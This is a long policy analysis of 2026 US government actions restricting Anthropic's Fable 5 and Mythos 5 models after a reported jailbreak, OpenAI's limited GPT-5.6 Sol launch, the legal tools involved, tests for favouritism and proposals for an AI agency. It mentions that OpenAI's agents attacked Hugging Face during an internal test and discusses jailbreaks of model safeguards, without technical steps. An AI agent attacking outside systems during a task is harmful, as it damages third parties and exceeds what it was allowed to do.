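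Anthropic's account has more public support, including an open letter backing the company signed by more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts. But Anthropic had an obvious reason to understate the problem. A jailbreak that exposes minor flaws in one demonstration might help a more patient attacker find serious ones, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 covers only what the testers had already found. An independent test could have settled much of this before the shutdown.

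Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

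Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and says it blocks the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. Spencer Fane reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best result the administration can claim for its intervention, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much of it required an 18-day shutdown.

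### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had shown the government the model's capabilities and its launch plans in advance. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a few partners it trusted, and it told officials who they were. The request changed who could use the model and when.

OpenAI did not consider Sol a critical cyber risk under its own safety policy. In tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI connected the limited launch to the president's order of 2 June, under which officials were still designing a review process. It accepted the delay as a "short-term step" but said reviews like this one were not sustainable.

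| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Legal instrument | A letter under export-control law | None, only a request |
| Stated reason | Foreign military intelligence might use the models | OpenAI cited the unfinished review process |
| Evidence from the government | A verbal account of one jailbreak, given to the company | None in public |
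| Company's objection | The flaw was narrow, other models shared it, and no statutory process applied | Such reviews were not sustainable |
| Duration | 18 days for Fable 5; 14 days before Mythos 5 partly returned | OpenAI expected wider release "in the coming weeks" |
| How it ended | Commerce withdrew the controls after three commitments | A delayed wider release, with no public finding on risk |

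### The tools officials can use

The president has no general power to approve AI models, so officials have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes or ask companies to cooperate. Their obligations to a company depend on which route they choose.

| Tool | What officials can do | Reasons and notice they owe | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Require a licence before foreigners get access | A private letter, effective at once, with no public comment | Mostly outside the APA, though a company can sue over legal authority or constitutional rights |
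| Procurement | Stop buying a company's models, or exclude it from defence contracts as a supply chain risk | For the exclusion, a written finding and notice to Congress | The courts can hear a challenge |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies report information relevant to national defence | Usually a published rule with 30 days for comment | The courts can hear a challenge to the demand |
| Informal pressure | Ask for a delay, a test or a narrower release | None | There is no order to appeal |

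The letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

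Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026). It can therefore take fewer officials to cut off a company's access to its foreign customers than to restore it.

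Commerce may also have exceeded its legal authority. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user only sends a question and receives an answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy, stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which Commerce has treated as a service outside its export rules.

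Commerce's past opinions make its position harder to defend. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department concluded that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

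Commerce could reply in two ways. It could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein explains, that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. He considers the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubts that it covers all foreign access. The second argument also fits Lutnick's letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models without identifying any dangerous category of answer.

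Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the question. Officials can often avoid a ruling by using doubtful authority briefly and then bargaining.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era, is more useful for finding out about a model than for stopping it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes using the Act to make developers report on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers. It also proposes making federal contracts conditional on a favourable pre-release evaluation. A developer could still release a model that failed, but it would lose the government as a customer.

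### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The government had already used its buying power against Anthropic in the winter, in a dispute unrelated to a release. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

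A customer may refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the supply chain designation is harder to justify. In the main defence statute on the subject, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious". Anthropic challenged it in federal court, and the case was still open in mid-June.

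The dispute affected how people saw the export controls. Reuters described the designation as retaliation. When the export controls followed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to kick Anthropic "out of our building—forever". Commerce may still have acted only because of the jailbreak, but it had published no standard that others could check its decision against, so it could not easily refute the suspicion that it was punishing an opponent.

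By September relations had improved. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that when Lutnick was asked whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant the security commitments, but an official applying a safety standard would more naturally have talked about the safeguards.

### The June order and the Super Intelligence Force

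Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities, was already a compromise. Trump rejected a draft in May after warnings that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Lawfare also quotes a source who gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

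In the order, Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on one company. The two actions are legally compatible because, according to the text in the Federal Register, the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models and another section preserves departments' existing powers. Developers would therefore have been wrong to read the disclaimer as a promise to leave releases alone.

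In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He answered that any company ignoring the order's review process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. The law firm HSF Kramer asks in *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) how voluntary such a review really is.

In practice, a developer that expects trouble shows the government its model early, agrees on the first users and waits for a signal before widening access. OpenAI's launch followed this pattern. Officials did not publish the formal framework, so the June cases remain the best public guide to how it works. They also show that cooperation does not guarantee a favorable outcome, since Anthropic too had given the government a preview of its model.

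The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to examine the risks and recommend a role for the government, so its report would be due around early February 2027. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It coordinates and advises, and any power to stop a model still belongs to the departments.

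Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. Its other members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, whom Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles. Michael's technical experience may be useful, but he has publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives, so he would be a poor choice to judge one of its models.

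Clayton seems unlikely to recommend a licensing agency. He has rejected a pause in development and argues that existing laws on consumer protection and product liability can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compares his approach to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and its safety. The comparison is odd for a sceptic of new regulation, because an airliner's design needs federal certification before the plane can carry passengers.

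### The case for executive decisions

The executive can act quickly. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, while an ordinary rule might have taken a year and a lawsuit weeks. If the jailbreak had given criminals a working cyberweapon, every day of public access would have mattered. Waiting for complete evidence can be a mistake when a model has hundreds of millions of users and nobody can undo the damage.

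But the argument from speed applies mainly to the first few days. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but not going weeks without one. Commerce forced the shutdown in one evening and took 18 days to end it. That gave officials time to write down their reasons, test rival models and hear Anthropic's reply.

Another advantage is that the executive can keep its evidence and methods secret. Officials may know from intelligence sources that a foreign government is trying to exploit a particular weakness, which they could not explain in an open proceeding. Under the June order, the NSA also keeps its tests of cyber capabilities classified so that attackers cannot learn exactly what it measures. In the Anthropic case, however, the known evidence came from a private company, and Anthropic had seen a demonstration. The government may have had other information, but it could still have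 published the general level of risk at which it would intervene.

There is also a democratic argument for letting the president decide. If a released model helps someone shut down a power grid, the public will blame the president, so it seems reasonable for the president to control the decision. Voters cannot remove the members of an expert commission. The argument is weaker for a second-term president, who cannot run again, and it also depends on voters knowing who decided and why. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick's letter, he declined to confirm or deny it and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

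The hardest argument to answer in favor of case-by-case decisions is the absence of a statute. Just Security concludes that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives. Harvard Law Review finds that the president's emergency sanctions powers fit even less well, partly because Congress barred him from using them to restrict "informational materials". Officials who believed Fable 5 was dangerous therefore had to use a doubtful legal power or do nothing.

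Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the lack of a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. The lack of a statute is therefore a good defence of a temporary emergency decision but not of a permanent system, particularly when the administration has advised Congress against creating a new AI rulemaking body.

### The case against

Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that "presidential regulation", by which they mean governing through the president's own powers and directives, is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by agencies. The June cases support all three criticisms, though to different degrees.

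Transparency was the clearest failure. Lutnick's letter was private, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. Bloomberg's story, which News Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he cited a fear of foreign military intelligence. Both accounts can be right, since Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts showing that the models created it.

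There was some accountability, but it was weak. Members of Congress wrote to Commerce within a week, questioned Kessler in July and complained about government by private letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted transparent rules that apply equally to everyone, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also challenged the bureau's priorities. These questions came after the restrictions had ended. Anthropic's customers had no part in the decision and received no notice before it took effect, although it interrupted their businesses.

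The administration's policy was unstable. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would withdraw Biden-era controls on AI exports because they burdened American companies. A year later Trump rejected a mild voluntary order and then signed a similar one. Ten days after the signing, Commerce imposed a tougher restriction than either order. The final letter to Anthropic lets Lutnick restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

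The same pattern existed before June. Scott Wallsten writes in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* that export controls, defence contracts and changes to the government's testing office were already shaping AI development without any strategy connecting them. He objects that nobody can tell whether these decisions add up to a sensible policy or work against one another, though he doesn't claim that each one was wrong.

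Case-by-case decisions may also discourage developers from being candid about risks. Anthropic had warned publicly about its model's hacking abilities and admitted that someone would eventually break the safeguards. In response to the shutdown, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". He has a point, but a developer could conclude that it should keep its next warning to itself. A public standard would reduce that temptation, because a company would know what it could disclose without risking an open-ended penalty.

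The Cato Institute, despite its dislike of regulation, argues that the White House has created a licensing system in disguise that may be worse than an "FDA for AI". Cato thinks an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would be slow and vulnerable to politics and industry influence, but that it would at least have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals, under limits set by Congress. Cato says that after June, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

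That comparison is convincing about procedure but less convincing about the total burden, because drug approval applies to every new medicine and can take years, while the June interventions affected two companies for weeks. A small developer far from the frontier might prefer an unpredictable government that never notices it to a predictable one that requires a long application. Cato's preference makes more sense for the leading developers, which officials are certain to notice.

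Cato also warns that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, and Kessler's remark about his bureau's tools gives that fear some support. The Anthropic case does not, because the company had taken part in testing. Commerce restricted its models anyway, which is evidence that a developer can do what officials ask before releasing a model and still not know whether the government will restrict it afterward.

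### What a published procedure would fix

Much of this would improve if Commerce published a procedure and followed it. A workable procedure would set a threshold for intervention, require written reasons, give the developer a few days to respond, and end any emergency restriction automatically unless officials renewed it with new findings. It could also require officials to test comparable models. In June, they would then have had to check whether GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and either restrict both companies or explain why they were treating them differently.

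Some of what officials would need to publish a standard for intervention already exists. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category in its export rules to publish the technical characteristics that concern it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to develop. The scale follows the scoring system that security experts use for software flaws. If officials had published a minimum score for intervention, Anthropic and Sacks could have argued about where one jailbreak fell on the scale, a question that outside experts could help answer.

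A procedure could also give officials milder remedies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the June shutdown partly on the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate responses. Officials could first ask a developer to block one type of request, then to limit access to known customers, and only then to withdraw the model. These steps would not have helped if Anthropic had refused every request, as Sacks says it did, but they would have put the refusal on record.

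A better procedure would not give Commerce power that Congress has withheld. If remote access is not an export, Commerce has no legal authority to decide on a licence for it, even after a fair hearing. A better procedure also would not supply the people and computers needed to test a model well. On its present budget, CAISI would have trouble examining several new models at once, and a deadline might make its work worse.

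Above all, the president can ignore or revoke a procedure he created, and nobody could enforce it in court under an order like the one issued in June. Officials would also still choose which models to investigate, so they could investigate a critic's model first while following every written step. A statute that lets developers enforce the procedure in court would help with the first problem and, to a lesser extent, the second.

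A statute on model releases would not limit the government's other powers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a contract, so no rule for approving models would have applied to it. Even if a president needed good reasons to block a company's new model, he or she could still tell every agency to stop buying the company's current one.

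## Telling when a government decision picks winners and losers

A government picks winners and losers when it treats companies differently and a difference in risk does not explain why. Harm to one company is not enough to show this, because any decision to hold back a model helps its developer's competitors. If officials block one of two rival models because it would help an amateur make a biological weapon, customers go to the other, but few people would call that unfair.

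"Picking winners and losers" needs a definition because opposing sides both use the phrase. In early May 2026 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Two weeks later the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) used the phrase against Anthropic and accused the company of wanting regulation to protect its market position. By mid-June Anthropic's newest models were offline, while OpenAI's best public model was still on sale.

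### A test in five steps

Anyone can check a complaint of this kind by working through the following steps in order.

1. Find the other company's model that is most similar in what it can do and who can use it.
2. Compare the evidence that each model is dangerous, and note who produced it.
3. Compare what officials did about each model, how binding it was and how long it lasted.
4. Find the reason officials gave, and check whether it applies equally to the other model.
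5. If part of the gap is still unexplained, ask whether lobbying, donations or personal hostility explains it better than risk does.

Political ties are the last thing to check because anyone who looks for them will always find some. Every large developer lobbies, and every administration has friends and enemies. These ties are evidence of favoritism only when differences in risk don't explain why the government treated developers differently.

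By the same test, officials favour a company if they treat it the same as a competitor whose model is far less dangerous.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an export-control letter, while the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the difference in treatment was favouritism depends first on which model should be compared with Fable 5, and that depends on what officials feared.

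They may have feared only the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. If so, Fable 5 should be compared with any model that finds the same software flaws. Anthropic says these include GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout.

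Officials may instead have feared that a better jailbreak could expose the powerful model behind Fable 5's safeguards. In that case, what weaker models can do is irrelevant, and the closest match is Sol. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. That comparison doesn't include Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

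Both sets of evidence come from companies with a stake in the answer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an outside measurement for two of the older models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It estimates the length of hacking tasks a model can complete, and both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends. This puts GPT-5.5 in the class of models that worried governments, though two models can both exceed a trend without being equally dangerous.

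The government treated Sol and Mythos 5 more similarly than the legal forms suggest. OpenAI announced Sol on 26 June and planned its public launch for 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the limits lasted 13 days. Approved organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days. But OpenAI could sell to its approved customers during the wait, whereas Anthropic had to cut off existing customers under threat of prosecution. This was partly because officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak after the launch, when they could no longer ask for a delay.

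Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government intervened because Sol had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was how it now handled "models of that caliber". This is the best evidence against favouritism, because the reason is general and would cover both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, called the request to OpenAI "decent evidence" that the government had not simply been targeting Anthropic.

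The source was anonymous and did not define "Mythos-like". Mowshowitz expected people to confuse a model that can do what otherwise only Mythos can do with one that can reproduce a single Mythos finding. The White House then denied having decided anything. When the limits ended after further testing by CAISI, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was up to the companies. By that account there was no decision, so there was no reason to publish.

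Officials left another decision unexplained on 26 June, when they let approved organizations return to Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 offline. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards, and the business news site PYMNTS noted that the administration had not said why it remained blocked. Risk could explain the difference, since a few vetted organizations are easier to trust than the whole public, but outsiders had to guess at that reason.

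Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so the warning did not reach the White House through Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Anthropic's loudest critic. A source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" of the two.

PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion, to ease tensions with the White House. The offer suggests that OpenAI was not sure of its protection. If the government accepted, it would own part of a company whose models it judges. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier discussed similar stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta, which would treat those four companies alike but put every other developer at a disadvantage.

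On this evidence, the charge of favouritism is weak when Mythos 5 is compared with Sol. It is stronger when Fable 5 is compared with GPT-5.5, because officials took Fable 5 off the market and left GPT-5.5 alone without explaining the difference. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know whether officials tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5, what they knew about foreign spies, and how Sol performed in CAISI's tests. On the day of the shutdown, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*), and the public record still doesn't rule out either explanation.

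### What thousands of tariff decisions show

Two companies are too few for statistical analysis, but trade policy offers a much larger sample. During Trump's first term, American companies filed 52,747 requests for exemptions from his new tariffs on Chinese goods. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided the requests case by case. It had published its criteria, which included whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests and whether a company could buy the product outside China.

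In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether political ties also mattered. They studied 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies, of which the government approved 14.6 percent. They measured each company's spending on lobbying and donations by its political action committee, the fund through which its employees support candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, to rule out donations made to win an exemption. They estimated how the chance of approval changed with each kind of spending, adjusting for company size.

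Donations to Republicans, who held the White House, were associated with more approvals, and donations to Democrats with fewer. The table applies the estimated effects to a company that starts with the average chance of approval. A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from the average.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in chance of approval | Resulting chance |
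|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points | About 18.5% |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points | About 11.2% |
| Spending on lobbying | +2.15 percentage points | About 16.8% |

The lobbying result has an innocent explanation, since lobbyists may give officials useful facts about a product. The penalty for donating to Democrats is harder to excuse, because a donation to the other party gives officials no information about whether a tariff on a product such as lawnmower parts does harm. Requests that met the stated criteria were also more likely to succeed, so politics distorted the decisions but did not fully determine them.

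Researchers can't assign donations at random, so Republican donors might have had better requests for some reason not captured in the data. Fotak and colleagues checked several such reasons, and their results held up when they left out certain states and industries and when they accounted for the jobs at stake. The results also held up in cases where several companies requested an exemption for the same product and got different answers, which is close to the ideal of finding a comparable model.

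*Section 301 and politics*, by Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, similarly found that a company in a county with a Republican vote share 10 percentage points higher had a 10 percent higher probability of approval. This evidence is weaker by itself, because Republican counties may also have different kinds of factories.

By contrast, Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals for exemptions from Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department ran that programme, and an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a department, oversaw it. That oversight may explain the difference, but the two programmes also differed in other ways, and two cases aren't enough to isolate the cause. The result also counts slightly in favour of the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models.

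A research brief for the Cato Institute on the same work cautions that the findings come from a single administration. They are still relevant to AI for two reasons. First, donations mattered even though the trade office had published its criteria, so publishing a safety standard would not by itself stop favouritism. Someone outside the office must also be able to check how officials apply it. Second, permission to release a model is a more valuable favour than a tariff exemption, because it benefits one developer, while an approved exemption covered every importer of the product, including the favoured company's competitors.

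### Other ways to tilt competition

Officials can also shift the market without stopping a model, even through general rules. The table lists seven ways they can do this and the evidence that would suggest they acted because of risk.

| Channel | Who may gain | What would support a safety explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A hold on one company's release | Rivals that keep selling | Officials ran the same tests on rival models |
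| Selective early access | The customers on the list | Published criteria that others could meet |
| Exemptions from a restriction | The companies excused | Similar applicants got the same answer |
| Government purchasing | Other suppliers | A security finding about the product itself |
| Size thresholds | Companies just below the line | The line follows dangerous capability |
| Compliance costs | Companies with large staffs | Each duty addresses a specific danger |
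| Scarce assessors | Companies that booked early | Published waiting times and a fair queue |

Early access mainly affects competition among a developer's customers. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to reporting quoted by Mowshowitz. If two security firms compete for the same hospital contract and only one is approved, that firm has a better tool for two weeks. Without the government, OpenAI would have chosen the customers itself, which isn't obviously fairer. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that whoever controls the infrastructure can determine which companies build successful applications on it. Published criteria for early access would help whether officials or developers choose.

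One way to judge a purchasing decision is to check whether officials act as though they believe their stated reason for it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around that designation and use new Anthropic models. That would be strange if officials believed the danger of sabotage was real. The administration could answer that the models pose less risk in a civilian agency than in a weapons system, but then a narrower restriction would have been enough.

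Foreign developers can gain from a restriction that applies equally to every American company. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. David Sacks warned that this was how America would lose the AI race. A long review gives customers more time to consider switching, though a benchmark result doesn't show that any have.

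### What a delay costs

Suppose two companies, A and B, each expect to earn $20 million a day from a new model, and the government holds back only A's model for 18 days. A loses $360 million during the hold. Some of its customers sign up with B in that time and may stay there, so A's losses may continue after the hold ends. B gains those customers without having improved its product.

Now suppose the government reviews both models for 30 days. Each company loses 30 × $20 million, or $600 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. A loses much more than it did in the 18-day hold, but neither company gains on the other. A company could reasonably prefer the longer review because it can plan for the delay and its rival faces the same one.

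These sums count delayed revenue as lost, which is roughly right if a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. If the replacement is delayed too, the developer earns part of that revenue later. The developer can usually still use the model in its own research during a release hold, so a delay may slow sales without slowing development.

A start-up in the same example has $30 million in the bank, costs of $10 million a month, and no revenue until it can release its model. The same 30-day review uses up $10 million, a third of its reserve. This is one-sixtieth of what A or B loses, but A and B can borrow against other products, while the start-up would run out of money after three months of waiting.

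A uniform rule can remove arbitrariness and still impose an unequal burden. Officials would have reviewed the start-up's model because of its risk, without singling out the company, but the review could still drive it out of the market.

Companies also have unequal access to officials. While CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, Axios reported. Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before its limited launch. A company with twelve engineers could not easily spare several of them for two weeks, and its founder probably could not reach the commerce secretary.

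### The fear that regulation protects incumbents

Critics of formal regulation start from this kind of example. The conservative newsletter amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails inspection never learns why. The shortage of inspectors would have the same effect as a ban. The start-up in the example above would run out of money six months before its appointment.

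The critics are also suspicious of the companies asking for rules. Vice President JD Vance said in September that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking to be regulated. The newsletter points out that established firms have reason to favour duties they can afford and their rivals can't. OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to the general worry by proposing that federal rules cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". If Congress wrote the law that way, the companies asking for it would bear most of the direct cost.

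That answer relies on tiers, which put heavier duties on larger developers. The FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest to use licensed assessors continuously. Tiers would spare the start-up entirely while it stayed small, but they work only as well as the measure used to separate developers. Brookings criticizes early American and European rules for basing thresholds on computing power instead of actual risk. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

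Established companies may also try to influence where the threshold is set. A Lawfare article discusses this problem for an industry body in which the regulated companies vote on the rules. The article proposes that the government supervisor, not the industry body, update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Officials could also designate individual companies that had structured themselves to escape the rules. Those designations would again be decisions about one company at a time, so each would need to pass the five-step test.

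Fee relief is simple but probably helps less than its supporters hope. In the example, the start-up spends its $10 million on salaries, computers and rent while it waits, and waiving a review fee would not reduce those expenses. A firm deadline would help more, as would permission to sell to a few vetted customers during the review. OpenAI had that kind of permission for Sol, and a small company would need it more.

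Adding assessors would directly shorten the queue. The newsletter proposes publishing waiting times, writing qualification standards that newcomers with different methods can meet, letting developers take valid test results from one assessor to another, and requiring written reasons when a model fails. The FRONTIER Act provides for a yearly study of the assessor market by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The study could reveal a shortage, but only after companies were already waiting, so the government should build capacity before the duty begins.

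More assessors would also make it easier to choose a lenient one. The newsletter acknowledges this and recommends that assessors disclose conflicts of interest and be tested regularly. For example, a supervisor could plant flaws in a model and count how many each assessor found. An assessor that missed most of them would lose its licence, even if it had a short queue.

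## Choosing a single expert agency

Supporters of a single expert agency want one public body to test frontier models and to write and enforce the rules for releasing them. They argue that the dangers cross the boundaries of existing agencies, that the few people who can assess those dangers should work together, that standing rules treat companies alike, and that whoever makes the rules should answer to the public. Each of these claims is partly true, but they support a narrower agency than some supporters want.

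### Testing the four premises

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson dispute that AI falls into gaps between existing agencies' responsibilities. In a 2023 article for the Federalist Society, they count 2.1 million civilian federal workers and more than 430 departments, several of which can already order unsafe products off the market. They argue that AI in a car raises different questions from AI in a police station, and that the agencies that deal with cars and policing already know the most about those questions. In their view, a single agency covering every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

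Existing agencies are better placed than a new one to judge most uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, is better placed to judge software that reads X-rays. But these agencies mostly regulate products, and a frontier model can be dangerous before anyone builds a product with it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which no federal safety regulator had the job of inspecting. Even for cyber risks alone, the June executive order divides roles among the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency (letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

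Creating a single agency changes the boundaries between agencies' responsibilities but doesn't remove them. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 to bring together duties scattered across federal departments, and air and water quality improved greatly afterwards. Yet Observer's *Don’t Rebuild the EPA We Had. Build the One We Need* (2026) notes that environmental programmes, energy regulators, water authorities and local governments still divide responsibility for the effects of data centres. An AI agency would have similar disputes over responsibility with the FDA for medical models and with the Pentagon for military ones.

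The scarcity of expertise is the best reason to put model testing in one place. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that even a minimal version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need $26 million a year. If five agencies each built one, they would spend $130 million a year and compete for the same few experts and scarce computing power.

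Thierer and Chilson accept that there is a common core of technical knowledge about AI, but they argue that knowing how a model works is not enough to decide how much risk to accept in a hospital. They are right, and some of the other necessary expertise can't be moved into a single agency either. Specialists in pathogens and nuclear weapons work in national laboratories and classified programmes, so an AI agency would have to borrow them.

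The premise about equal treatment gives weaker support. An agency that writes rules in advance has to apply them to every company they cover, but the trade office in the tariff study had also published its criteria, and political donations were still associated with different outcomes. Congress could also order the Commerce Department to write general rules without creating a new body. The advantage of a single agency is that one staff would apply the same tests to every company. In June, different offices dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI, which made their treatment harder to compare.

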